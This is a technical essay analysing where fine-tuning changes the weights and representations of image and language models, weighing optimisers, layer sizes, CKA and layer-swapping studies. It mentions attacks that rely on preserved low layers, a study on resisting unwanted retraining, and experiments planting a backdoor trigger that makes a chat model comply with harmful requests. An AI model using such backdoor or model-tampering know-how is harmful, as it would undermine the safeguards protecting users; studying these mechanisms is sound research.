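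| Optimiser used in pretraining | First layer's gradient norm | Divided by the norm of the weights | Divided by √(number of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Lower than other layers | In the middle of the range | 2–3 times other layers |
| AdamW | Higher than other layers | Much higher than other layers | Over 10 times other layers |

This is the best-controlled evidence on any of the explanations, since each comparison changes only one factor. The choice of gradient measure also matters a lot, since the first layer of the SGD-pretrained ResNet has the smallest gradients by one measure and the largest by another. That layer has few weights, but each has a fairly large gradient.

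Kumar and colleagues say they cannot explain why AdamW pretraining would affect the first layer in particular. They measured gradients only at the start of fine-tuning, so they don't show how far each layer had moved by the end.

Their accuracy results suggest that how much the first layer changes matters. They tested the fine-tuned models on images somewhat different from the training images, such as photographs after training on sketches. Average accuracy across seven models and five datasets was 72.0% with SGD and 76.0% with AdamW. Freezing the first layer, which holds only about 0.7% of the weights in a base-size vision transformer, raised SGD's accuracy to 76.7% but AdamW's by only half a point. This is probably because SGD changes the first layer too much and AdamW doesn't. In one of the vision transformers, the first layer's gradients were about five times larger than the other layers',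 and giving that layer a learning rate five times smaller raised accuracy from 67.9% to 75.0%.

If an owner follows this advice and freezes the network's bottom layers, those layers keep exactly the same weights as the source model. In the ResNets, the frozen layers include the one that Ban and Dong's attack targets.

These experiments concern images, and language models rarely combine AdamW pretraining with SGD fine-tuning. A related mismatch arises with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each matrix's update so that it stretches all directions about equally. Before any extra scaling factor, the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a norm of about 64η whatever the size of the gradient, so a single step moves blocks of equal shape by about the same amount, as Adam's first step does. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make language models resist unwanted retraining, found that fine-tuning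 is less effective when its optimiser differs from the one used in pretraining. Against the study's Muon-trained models, an attacker using AdamW made slower progress than one using Muon. This result concerns the speed of learning and doesn't settle whether a mismatch also shifts change towards a language model's low layers.

### Layer size

The √n in the size of an Adam step has a large effect in convolutional networks, whose layers differ greatly in size. The first convolution of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 9,408 weights. A 3-by-3 convolution near the output connects 512 channels to 512 channels and has about 2.36 million. Move every weight in both layers by the same amount, and the later layer's change has a norm about 16 times larger:

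√2,359,296 / √9,408 = 1,536 / 97 ≈ 16

ConvNeXt is more extreme. Kumar and colleagues count about 6,500 weights in its first layer and 415,000, 1.7 million, 58 million and 27 million in its four stages. If every weight moved by the same amount, the norm of the change in each stage would be 8, 16, 94 and 64 times that of the first layer. A plot of these norms would rise steeply for most of the network's depth, even though all the weights had moved equally far.

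Ban and Dong rescaled each plot as a whole, which does not correct for differences in layer size. Some of the rise in their two ResNet curves could therefore come from layer size, but their plots can't show how much.

Relative change, which divides the change by the norm of the original weights, cancels the √n factor but doesn't make layers fully comparable. Layers with more inputs usually have smaller individual weights, because standard random initialization gives them smaller starting values. Each filter in ResNet-50's first convolution has 147 inputs, and each filter in the late one has 4,608. If the weights were still about as large as at initialization, moving every weight by the same amount would make the late layer's relative change √(4,608/147), or about 5.6, times the first layer's. Training changes the sizes of the weights, so the real ratio would differ.

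Layer size cannot explain why the curve also rises for the third of Ban and Dong's models, a vision transformer whose 12 blocks all have the same shape. For the same reason, it cannot explain a rise across the equal-sized blocks of a language model.

The size calculations are exact, but how much size contributes to the published image curves is an inference. Anyone with both sets of weights could check it by dividing each layer's norm by √n and replotting the curves.

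### Learning rates that shrink towards the input

Some fine-tuning recipes deliberately make the low layers change less. In *layer-wise learning-rate decay*, each layer's learning rate is a fixed fraction of the rate of the layer above. The reasoning is that low layers hold general features worth preserving.

The standard recipe for fine-tuning MAE models uses this technique. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which introduced MAE, specifies AdamW with a base learning rate of 0.001 and a decay factor of 0.75. Going down from the twelfth block to the first applies the factor 11 times:

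0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.042

The first block's learning rate is therefore about 4% of the top block's. Adam's steps are proportional to the learning rate, so the first block's first step is smaller by the same factor. AdamW also multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the low layers are pulled less strongly towards zero too. This recipe alone could produce a curve like the one Ban and Dong drew for their MAE model.

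Ban and Dong name no optimiser, learning rate or layer-wise decay for their fine-tuned models in the paper or its supplement, so it is unknown whether these settings explain their curve of weight change by layer. They took their vision transformer's weights from the public MAE release, so they may well have used the recipe published with it. SGD fits the curve less well, because MAE was pretrained with AdamW, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models pretrained with AdamW had their largest gradients in the first layer. However, MAE was not one of the seven models in that study, and Ban and Dong's curve may leave out the layer that turns patches into vectors.

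The cause of the pattern may not matter to an attacker. If most owners follow the standard recipe, most fine-tuned MAE models will have low layers close to the source, and an attack that relies on this will work equally well whether the cause is the recipe or the features themselves. But if the recipe is the cause, the pattern could weaken or disappear in a model whose owner trained every layer at the same rate. To settle the question, one could fine-tune the same MAE model once with a decay factor of 0.75 and once with a factor of 1, and compare the two curves.

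The recipe for MAE, an image model, credits layer-wise decay to ELECTRA, a 2020 model that reads text but does not generate it. The two recipes available for generative language models show no sign of it. The attacker in *DETER* uses the same peak learning rate for all parameter groups when fine-tuning with Muon. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, list one learning rate for full fine-tuning, 0.00001, and mention no decay between layers. Two recipes are too few to represent the field, but they suggest that image and language models could differ because of how they are fine-tuned rather than because of the type of data.

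A factor of 0.75 would have a much stronger effect in a deep language model. A 32-block model has 31 steps from the top block to the bottom, so the bottom block's learning rate would be about 7,500 times smaller than the top block's. This would in practice freeze the lowest blocks.

### What passes down through the network

Backpropagation computes gradients from the output layer down. In a plain stack of layers, each layer multiplies the gradient by its own derivative. If every layer shrinks the gradient by a fifth, the gradient that reaches the bottom of a 32-layer stack is 0.8³¹ of the original, or about a thousandth, so SGD would barely change the low layers.

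Residual connections keep the gradient from vanishing before it reaches the lowest layers. Each block adds its output F(x) to its input x, so the derivative of the sum is 1 + F′(x), where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Even if F′(x) is small, the identity term passes the gradient down unchanged. The lowest block therefore receives the full gradient from the top block's output, plus the gradient that passes through the blocks in between.

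Most current language models also rescale the running sum to a standard length before each block uses it, a design called *pre-normalisation*. Because the sum grows with depth, a given change in it has less effect on the rescaled input to later blocks, so less of the gradient comes back through them.

A rough calculation shows the combined effect. Suppose the token embedding and every block's output have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The sum entering block l then has length √l, and passing back through that block multiplies the gradient's squared length by about 1 + 1/l. From block 32 down to block 2, the product is

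(3/2) × (4/3) × … × (33/32) = 33/2 = 16.5

The gradient reaching the first block is therefore about four times (√16.5) as long as the one at the top. Under these assumptions, SGD would change the low blocks more than the high ones, and Adam's first step would cancel the difference. Real blocks are not random, so the calculation shows only that this architecture doesn't force the gradient to shrink on its way down.

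This cannot explain the contrast between images and text, because both kinds of model share the cause, though it may affect the shape of both curves. All three of Ban and Dong's models have residual connections, and their vision transformer also normalises each block's input first.

Two differences between the tasks seem more promising as explanations, although the evidence for both is indirect. The first is that someone who adapts an image model to recognise types of car has to replace its final layer, the classifier, with one that starts from random weights. Kumar and colleagues expected large gradients in that layer because of the random weights, and found them. The layers just below must then adapt to an output layer that is changing quickly. A language model usually keeps its output matrix, because it still predicts tokens from the same vocabulary after fine-tuning. One could test this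 idea by training the new classifier first, with everything else frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model and measuring how far the other layers move.

Image networks and language models also differ in their lowest layer. An image network applies its first filters at every position of every picture, so all their weights receive a gradient at every step. A language model looks up one row of its embedding table for each token, so the row for a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data receives no gradient through the lookup. In models such as Llama 2, which use a separate matrix for the output, that row changes only through weight decay, if any is applied. A small dataset could therefore leave most of the embedding table untouched while changing every block above it. If fine-tuning moves only a tenth of the rows, the norm of the table's change is about 32% (√0.1) of what it would be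 if every row had moved as far.

### A thousand fine-tuned language models

Harada and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on 12 base models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters each, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used ten English datasets covering general instructions, programming, mathematics and older language tasks. The runs included both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and 1,059 of 1,070 finished. Most used 1,000 examples, and the main comparisons cover ten of the 12 models.

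Harada and colleagues plotted the size of the weight change against relative depth, where 0 is the input and 1 the output, and found that it increased towards the upper layers. Ban and Dong's image models showed the same trend, and Zhao and colleagues also found that the top layers move furthest when a base model learns to follow instructions. Harada and colleagues call their measure the raw magnitude of the change, which suggests that it is absolute. If the upper layers also have larger weights, the relative change could rise less or not at all.

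Layer size can't be the main cause of this rise, because the blocks are all the same size. Layer-wise learning-rate decay is also unlikely, since the settings for full fine-tuning include only one learning rate. Harada and colleagues don't name the optimiser. If it was Adam or AdamW, as is usual for such models, differences in gradient size would largely cancel, and the rise would need another cause, such as gradients that are more consistent from batch to batch in the upper layers. That could happen if all the examples in a dataset call for the same style of answer and the layers near the output control much of that style. No one has tested this explanation on these models, but it could be tested by recording how often gradients change sign in each block during training.

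For each depth, Harada and colleagues calculated the correlation between the size of the weight change and the overall gain in benchmark accuracy. The correlation peaked at a relative depth of about 0.6, around block 19 in a 32-block model, and was weaker towards both ends. The changes at that depth were not the largest, but their pattern was the most similar across source models.

This doesn't prove that changes in the middle layers cause the gains. Some datasets helped most models, while others, such as FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, made them worse on most benchmarks. A dataset that suits a model might both raise its scores and move its middle layers, even if the movement doesn't cause the higher scores. In the same experiments, training text that the source model already predicted well was a strong sign of later gains. To test for causation, researchers could train only the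 middle layers and compare the result with training only the top or bottom layers. Harada and colleagues suggest middle-layer training as a possible way to save effort. If developers trained only those layers, the low layers of their models would be identical to the source model's.

The team also measured the *intrinsic dimension* of the activations, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe where a set of inputs falls in a layer's space. Points scattered along a curved line have an intrinsic dimension of about 1, even if each point has thousands of coordinates. The team fed 9,974 training prompts to ten source models and 100 fine-tuned versions and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token. Fine-tuning hardly altered the intrinsic dimension in the lower half of the network. From about 60% of the way up, the fine-tuned models had clearly higher values,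 except for Yi1.5-9B.

This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning leaves the low layers' activations largely unchanged, because intrinsic dimension, like CKA, doesn't change when the activations are rotated. It also stays the same if a curved line bends into a different shape.

Fine-tuned models also appear to keep much of their source model's behaviour. Harada and colleagues measured the probability that each of 757 fine-tuned models assigned to the text of 1,950 benchmark questions, then drew a two-dimensional map that placed similar models close together. The models grouped almost perfectly by source model and only weakly by training dataset. With longer training, models from the same source drifted towards a common region regardless of their training dataset. The map cannot show which layers are responsible for this similarity.

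Tan and colleagues had difficulty finding preserved layers, but this is compatible with Harada and colleagues' curve, because the low layers can change even if they change less than all the others. The two studies also cover different stages of training, since Tan and colleagues started from a chat model and Harada and colleagues started from base models.

The pattern of change across layers doesn't determine how much the weights change overall, as the published recipes show. The MAE recipe multiplies its base rate of 0.001 by the batch size divided by 256, so the top block learns at 0.004 with batches of 1,024 images. Layer-wise decay lowers the first block's rate to about 0.00017, which is still roughly 17 times the rate that Harada and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The MAE recipe also runs for 100 passes through ImageNet, or about 125,000 steps, while a language model that sees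 1,000 examples ten times in batches of 32 takes roughly 310. Fine-tuning an image model on a small dataset would take far fewer steps. Even so, the "stable" first block of an image model could easily move further, weight for weight, than any block of a briefly fine-tuned language model.

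## Where the representations of language models change

Fine-tuning can leave activations near the input almost unchanged and greatly change those near the output, even if it moves every block's weights by the same amount. Each block adds to a running sum, so differences between the source model and the fine-tuned model build up from block to block. Early activations could therefore be stable even though Tan and colleagues struggled to find a layer of Llama 2 with unchanged weights.

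### How differences build up

Suppose that, for a given input, fine-tuning changes each block's output by a vector of length ε. If these changes point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, and after l blocks the two running sums differ by

ε√l

The difference is about 1.4ε after 2 blocks and 5.7ε after 32. If all the changes point the same way, their lengths add directly, giving 2ε and 32ε.

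This calculation does not include amplification. From the second block on, each block receives an input that already differs from the source model's, and the block may magnify or shrink that difference. If every block magnified it by 5%, unrelated changes would add up to about 15ε after 32 blocks but only about 1.5ε after 2.

The calculation also leaves out the growth of the running sum. Suppose the embedding and every block's output have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The sum then has length √33, or about 5.7, after 32 blocks. As a share of the sum's length at that point, the difference grows only from 0.8ε after 2 blocks to 1.0ε after 32 if the changes are unrelated, but from 1.2ε to 5.6ε if they are aligned.

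Cosine similarity ignores length, so it depends on the size of the difference relative to the sum. If the similarity falls steeply with depth, the accumulation of unrelated changes is probably not the only cause. The changes may point in similar directions, the blocks may amplify them, or the upper blocks may change more than the lower ones. The argument is strongest at the bottom of the network, where few changes have accumulated, but it does not give a value for ε, which has to be measured.

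### The drop near the output

Researchers studied this question before chat models existed, using BERT, a 2018 model that reads text but does not generate it. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers, though how far down the changes reach depends on the task.

Zhao and colleagues made the most detailed layer-by-layer comparison for current generative models. They studied released base models and their instruction-following versions, using Mistral-7B and the OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because each offers a version made by supervised fine-tuning alone. For the main comparison, they fed both versions 1,000 texts from each of seven benchmarks and averaged each text's activations over its tokens.

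In OLMo2-32B, CKA stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The shift between the two models' average representations also grows mainly in the late layers. In a 40-layer model, it stays below 1.0 for the first 35 layers and exceeds 12.0 by the last.

Some of that jump may come from longer vectors. In the last fifth of the network, the spectral norm of the activations, which measures how far they stretch along their strongest direction, climbs above 500 in both the base and fine-tuned models. The same proportional difference between the models' activations is then a larger distance. Longer vectors don't explain the drop in CKA, which does not depend on overall length.

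Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how far the attention weights moved. In OLMo2-13B, the change is about 0.05 in the early layers, climbs steadily after the midpoint and passes 0.10 in the final layer. They suggest that gradients weaken as they travel back to the bottom layers, which then act as a frozen feature extractor. "Frozen" seems too strong for layers that move about half as far as the final one. Gradients can also reach the bottom layers through residual connections without weakening, and Adam evens out much of the difference in gradient size between layers.

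Representations may change more near the top of the model mainly because changes accumulate from block to block, and less because the weights of later blocks change more. Suppose each block's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights, and the changes in different blocks are unrelated. If the weights of all 40 blocks changed equally, the representation would change 4.5 times as much after the last block as after block 2. With the weight changes of OLMo2-13B, it would change about 5.8 times as much.

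In the same model, weight change and cosine similarity have a correlation of −0.79 across layers. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because the activations came from the released models while the weight changes came from a separate fine-tuning run, and because any two quantities that both trend with depth will correlate.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing whether the low layers still serve the same function by replacing blocks of layers in the base model with their fine-tuned counterparts, and the reverse. For OLMo2-13B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The low layers of the two models are evidently almost interchangeable on this test, but so are all the others. A task on which the base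 and fine-tuned models perform very differently would be a better test.

### Fine-tuning for a single task

The best evidence on fine-tuning for tasks narrower than instruction following comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each and between 9,900 and 36,000 training examples. All runs used AdamW without weight decay for one to three passes through the data, and most used a learning rate of 0.00002.

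Li and colleagues compared representations token by token. Across all four models and six datasets, the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, where CKA dropped to about 0.7–0.9. In Llama-2-7B, this is about the last three of the 32 blocks.

Changes in attention, by contrast, do not consistently grow towards the output, and the layers with the largest changes vary by model and task. For each token, an attention head assigns shares, adding up to 1, that determine how much information the token takes from itself and from each earlier token. Li and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed these shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical.

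Some of the attention changes are very large, with average values reaching roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. With natural logarithms, a head that used to attend entirely to one token would score 7 if that token's share of its attention fell to 0.09%. CKA can stay high despite such large shifts, since a head may redirect its attention without adding much to the running sum. A high CKA score therefore doesn't prove that everything inside a layer works as before.

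Li and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to each intermediate representation, a method called the *logit lens*, to see how early they could recover the correct answer. Fine-tuning improved the results mostly in the later layers. This is poor evidence that the low layers stayed the same, because the method worked badly on them both before and after fine-tuning and could easily have missed a change.

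Zhao and colleagues used a similar probe on OLMo2-32B, predicting the next token directly from intermediate layers. Accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then rose above 0.60 on MMLU within the last 14. If the upper layers turn internal representations into particular words, training the model to answer in a new style or format would plausibly affect them most.

### Language models that control robots

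Robot-control models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Many are built on language models, so they show what happens when fine-tuning completely changes the type of output.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, compared two robot-control models, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, that both contain a 32-layer Llama 2. OpenVLA produces movements as tokens, much as a language model produces words. OpenVLA-OFT has a new output network that produces movements directly as numbers. They gave both models the same 50 images from each of four task sets, averaged the activations, and computed the cosine similarity between the two models' averages at each layer.

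The last column of the table shows how large a change perpendicular to the original vector would produce each score, as a fraction of that vector's length.

| Layer | Cosine similarity | Equivalent sideways change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970–0.989 | 15–25% |
| 1–15 | Above 0.999 | Under 4.5% |
| 16–28 | 0.997 falling to 0.980 | 8% rising to 20% |
| 31 | 0.917–0.938 | 37–43% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the final third of the network and leaves the early and middle layers intact. The lowest layer doesn't fit this conclusion well, since its representations agree less closely between models than those of the 15 layers above it. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to a difference in the input embeddings.

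The similarity recovers at once, which is odd because a difference in the running sum at layer 0 stays there unless a later block cancels it. This may be because the next blocks add much longer vectors that both models share. For example, if one model's sum has length 1 and the other's differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 0.2, their cosine is 0.98. If the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to both sums, is then added to each, the cosine rises to 0.9998, although the difference is still 0.2. Normalisation would shrink the difference before the next block uses it, but the learned scale factors that follow could enlarge it again. A small difference could therefore still have an effect even when the cosine is above 0.999.

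The new output network probably accounts for much of the change in the top layers. When Grant and colleagues compared four OpenVLA-OFT models trained on different sets of tasks, the similarity at layer 31 was 0.973–0.992, much higher than between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT. This fits the idea that the layers just below a new output layer have to adapt to it, as may happen with a new classifier in an image model. But OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT had both already learned robot control, so comparing them doesn't show what changed when Llama 2 first became part of a robot controller.

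*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) examines that earlier step in another model by comparing the robot controller with the vision-language model it came from. After standard training on demonstrations, CKA between the two models' text-token representations falls with depth, reaching 0.34 at layer 24, and the controller loses much of the original model's ability to answer questions about images. When training also pushes each layer to reproduce the original model's representations, CKA averages 0.95 across the layers. A model can therefore learn a new kind of output without the large change in its later layers.

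### Where changes affect behaviour

The running sum near the output includes the effects of changes in all earlier layers, so the representations can differ most there even if the changes that produce the new behaviour are in lower layers. One way to find out where the changes matter is to undo them a few layers at a time.

Liu and colleagues tested five chat models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. They replaced five neighbouring layers of the fine-tuned model at a time with the original layers and measured the model's loss (its prediction error) on test examples. They call a layer *critical* if replacing the group around it raises the loss sharply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss is highest when the replaced layers are in the middle of the network. Other models have different patterns, but each model's pattern is fairly stable across datasets, with an average rank correlation between 0.61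 and 0.87.

Liu and colleagues found that the critical layers can be predicted before fine-tuning by using CKA to compare each layer of the source model with its neighbours. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, representations change most sharply between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15. Replacing the layers with the sharpest changes also does the most harm, with rank correlations of −0.84 to −0.88 between neighbour similarity and loss. These results are compatible with the late drop that Zhao and colleagues found, because that study compared the same layer in two models rather than different layers of one model.

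Liu and colleagues measure the effect of undoing changes made by fine-tuning, not the size of those changes, though they describe critical layers as the ones fine-tuning modifies most. A small change in an important direction can matter more than a large one elsewhere. The restored layers may also work poorly with their fine-tuned neighbours, as Yosinski and colleagues found when they froze part of an image network. Because the experiment replaces layers in groups of five, it cannot isolate the last two or three, where activations differ most.

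Training experiments provide some support for the focus on the middle layers. When Liu and colleagues trained only the five most critical layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the loss fell faster than when they trained only the five least critical ones and came close to the result of training the whole model.

They also tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. When every layer was trainable, GPT-4 judged 35.0% of the backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to be fully harmful. Freezing the five least critical layers reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five most critical reduced it to 9.0%. Freezing any five layers evidently helps, but the choice of layers matters.

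Zhao and colleagues found a similar advantage for middle layers when they restricted LoRA to part of the network. In OLMo2-7B, training one middle segment gave 37.5% accuracy on school maths problems, against 28% for LoRA across all layers. In OLMo2-13B, training only the bottom fifth gave 22%, against 27% for all layers. They also tested each tenth of the 13B model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. Accuracy was 45.0% for the lowest tenth, 47.7% for the fifth-lowest and 38.2% for the highest. In these tests, concentrating training on the layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly.

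Li and colleagues measured importance differently, using *edge attribution patching*, which estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to its answers. It approximates the effect of replacing the signal a connection carries with one from a corrupted input, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. The rankings held up when the researchers actually made the replacements. Corrupting the 400 highest-ranked connections reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random ones.

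The important connections clustered in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relation between change and importance weak but give no correlation coefficient.

Their result does not show that large changes have little effect, because edge attribution patching identifies what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, including abilities that the source model already had. A layer can therefore be essential without having changed. Replacing fine-tuned layers with the originals tests more directly which changes matter.

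### Large directions and small changes

Most of the evidence for stable low layers consists of high CKA scores, and these can hide large changes. Suppose a representation has one direction with a variance of 100 and 100 other directions with a variance of 1 each, so that the single large direction carries half the total variance. Fine-tuning leaves the large direction alone but replaces the activations in all the others with unrelated values. With many test inputs, the formula for linear CKA gives

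100² / (100² + 100 × 1²) = 10,000 / 10,100 ≈ 0.99

The score is 0.99 even though 100 of the 101 directions have changed completely. If fine-tuning instead replaced only the large direction, CKA would be 0.01. The scores differ because a direction's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, used LoRA to train four chat models to give harmful medical advice. In the three larger ones, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, similarity to the original model, measured by linear CKA, was lowest at the final layer, much as in the studies by Zhao and by Li. They traced this to a few hidden dimensions with very large values.

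They then rescaled every dimension to the same variance before computing CKA, a version they call *whitened CKA*. The lowest score moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, but stayed at the final layer in Qwen2.5-14B. In the example with 101 directions, if each direction is one hidden dimension, the same rescaling changes the 0.99 to 0.01.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also tested whether the differences affected behaviour. As the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers, they replaced its representation at layer 13 with the source model's, a technique called *activation patching*. Its answers became almost as safe as they were before fine-tuning. The layers above 13 still had their fine-tuned weights, so much of the harmful change must have entered the running sum by layer 13, well before the layers where ordinary CKA drops.

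Layer 13 is not among the lowest layers, and a test on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, suggests that those layers played little part. Ordinary CKA stays high in the model's early layers and falls in the last three of 24. The model recommended urgent care for 29.0% of 93 emergencies before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. Restoring the source model's activations at layer 22 raised the rate to 22.6%, while restoring them at the third layer produced no significant recovery (7.5%).

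The recovery at layer 22 doesn't show that layer 22 caused the problem, because the running sum there includes the changes from every block up to that point. The failure at the third layer is more informative because it suggests that, at least with LoRA, any changes fine-tuning made to the lowest layers mattered little for this behaviour. The test covers one small model and one narrow kind of harm.

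CKA has other weaknesses, which mean that a high or low score can't settle whether two layers do the same job. Klabunde and colleagues describe a case in which moving a single data point reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. They also describe a case in which researchers removed some of a representation's principal components (the directions along which its activations vary), and CKA remained high even after accuracy had dropped by over 15 percent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero, for example if one contains many duplicates of a feature.

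The number of test inputs also affects the score. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with D dimensions and N inputs, the standard formula gives about D / (D + N), which is 0.80 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Real activations concentrate in far fewer directions, so the inflation should be much smaller, but scores that are all close to 1 still call for caution. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a less biased estimator and notes that the choice of estimator can greatly affect the result. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that variants of CKA give different scores on the same data. Comparing the 0.94 at the top of OLMo2-32B with the 0.7–0.9 that Li and colleagues report therefore doesn't show which models changed more.

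Averaging can hide changes too. Zhao and colleagues average over all the tokens in a text before computing CKA. If fine-tuning changed the representation of only one token in a 256-token text, the average would move only about 0.4% as far as that token's representation. Grant and colleagues compare averages over many images, which can agree closely even if the representations of individual images have changed. Liu and colleagues use only the last token. Li and colleagues compare representations token by token, which avoids these problems but still gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

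A more convincing test of the low layers would compare the two models at each token, rescale the dimensions and report the relative size of the difference alongside CKA. It would also need to include adversarial strings, because these studies used only ordinary text and images. Two models that respond similarly to ordinary sentences may respond differently to the odd token sequences that an attack such as GCG produces.

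## Kinds of training that reach the low-level layers

Zhao and colleagues studied instruction-following models, which were trained to respond in new ways to ordinary English, and found that their representations changed most near the output. Training on a new kind of input should change the layers nearest the input more. Whether a private model keeps the low-level layers of the model it was fine-tuned from may therefore depend on what it was trained to do, as well as on the training method.

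### Changed inputs in image classifiers

The idea has a precedent in image networks. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one part of a network at a time and froze the rest. They compared the results with those from training every layer on the same small dataset.

| What changed | Best part to train | Accuracy, that part only | Accuracy, all layers |
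|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | Embedding layer | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Satellite images from other regions and years | Last three blocks | 44.9% | 38.9% |
| Reversed labels (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on) | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Images from different hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which changes the raw input, while images from different regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which later layers detect.

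A two-layer network shows why. Let the output be vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer's matrix, v the last layer's weights and φ a simple nonlinear function. Suppose a corruption replaces every image x with Ax, and that A has an inverse. Changing B to BA⁻¹ repairs the network completely, because

BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx

Every layer above the first then receives the same input as before. If the corruption halves the brightness of every pixel, A⁻¹ doubles it, so the new first matrix is 2B. The first layer's relative change is 100% and the last layer's is zero, the reverse of the pattern Ban and Dong reported.

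The best layer to train is not necessarily the one that changes most when all layers are trained. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that the two are related. They damaged one block of a trained network with random noise and found that the ratio of a layer's gradient norm to its weight norm was highest in that block. With the Adam optimizer, though, a larger gradient does not necessarily change the weights proportionally more.

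### New languages and vocabulary

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a corrupted image is text in a language that was rare in its training data. The embeddings of that language's tokens have had little training, and the low blocks have had little training in combining those tokens into words.

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instruction examples, mostly in Tibetan. They computed the L2 norm of the change in each of 435 components, counting each matrix and bias vector separately. The largest changes were in the input embeddings and the output matrix, followed by MLP matrices in the middle and later blocks. After the first stage, the largest norm was 28.6 and the median was 0.89.

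Raw norms tend to be larger for larger matrices, and the embedding table is by far the largest, with 311 million weights against 22.5 million in an MLP matrix. If every weight moved equally, the table's norm would be 3.7 times that of an MLP matrix. The median is also low partly because many of the 435 components are short vectors.

More seriously, Qwen2.5-3B as released uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores. Unless training split this matrix in two, the two largest changes are the same change listed twice. Much of that change could then come from the output side, where the model had to learn to write Tibetan. Sharing the matrix also means that training can change the embeddings of unused tokens, because the output calculation scores every token in the vocabulary and so sends a gradient to every row.

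Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of about 1.0 between the changes in the two stages and conclude that the second stage consolidated the first. But the correlation is between the sizes of the changes, so it is little evidence of their direction. The second stage also changed the components much less, by an average of 0.36 compared with 2.29 in the first, and used a learning rate five times lower.

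The evidence is clearer in models with separate input and output matrices. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 7-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning almost never changed the token embeddings, but it changed the output matrix considerably. The input-pressure account predicts this, because mathematics in a familiar language gives the model no new vocabulary to learn.

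In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) provide the best comparison within one source model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on English mathematics problems and on general instructions in Japanese, Swahili, Telugu or Bengali. For each matrix, they counted the rows whose average change exceeded a threshold.

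In the language models, the attention matrices changed most in roughly the first two and last two of the 32 blocks, while the MLPs changed only near the output. In the mathematics models, the lower 16 blocks were largely unchanged. In one of those models, 93% of the rows of an attention matrix in block 29 (numbering from 0 to 31) changed by more than the threshold, but no more than about 4% of the rows of any matrix in block 0 did. The threshold for the Japanese model was nearly twice as high as for the mathematics model, so the two maps can't be used to compare total change, only to see where each model changed most.

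Bandarkar and colleagues then restored the first five and last two blocks of the mathematics models to their original values, and the models kept their improved scores. This produces a specialised model whose lowest five blocks are identical to the source's. But the test doesn't show that the changes to the low blocks were especially dispensable, because the last two blocks had changed a great deal and restoring them did no harm either. When the researchers undid the smallest changes, wherever they occurred, they could restore 20–30% of the model before performance suffered. Seven of 32 blocks is 22%, which is within that range.

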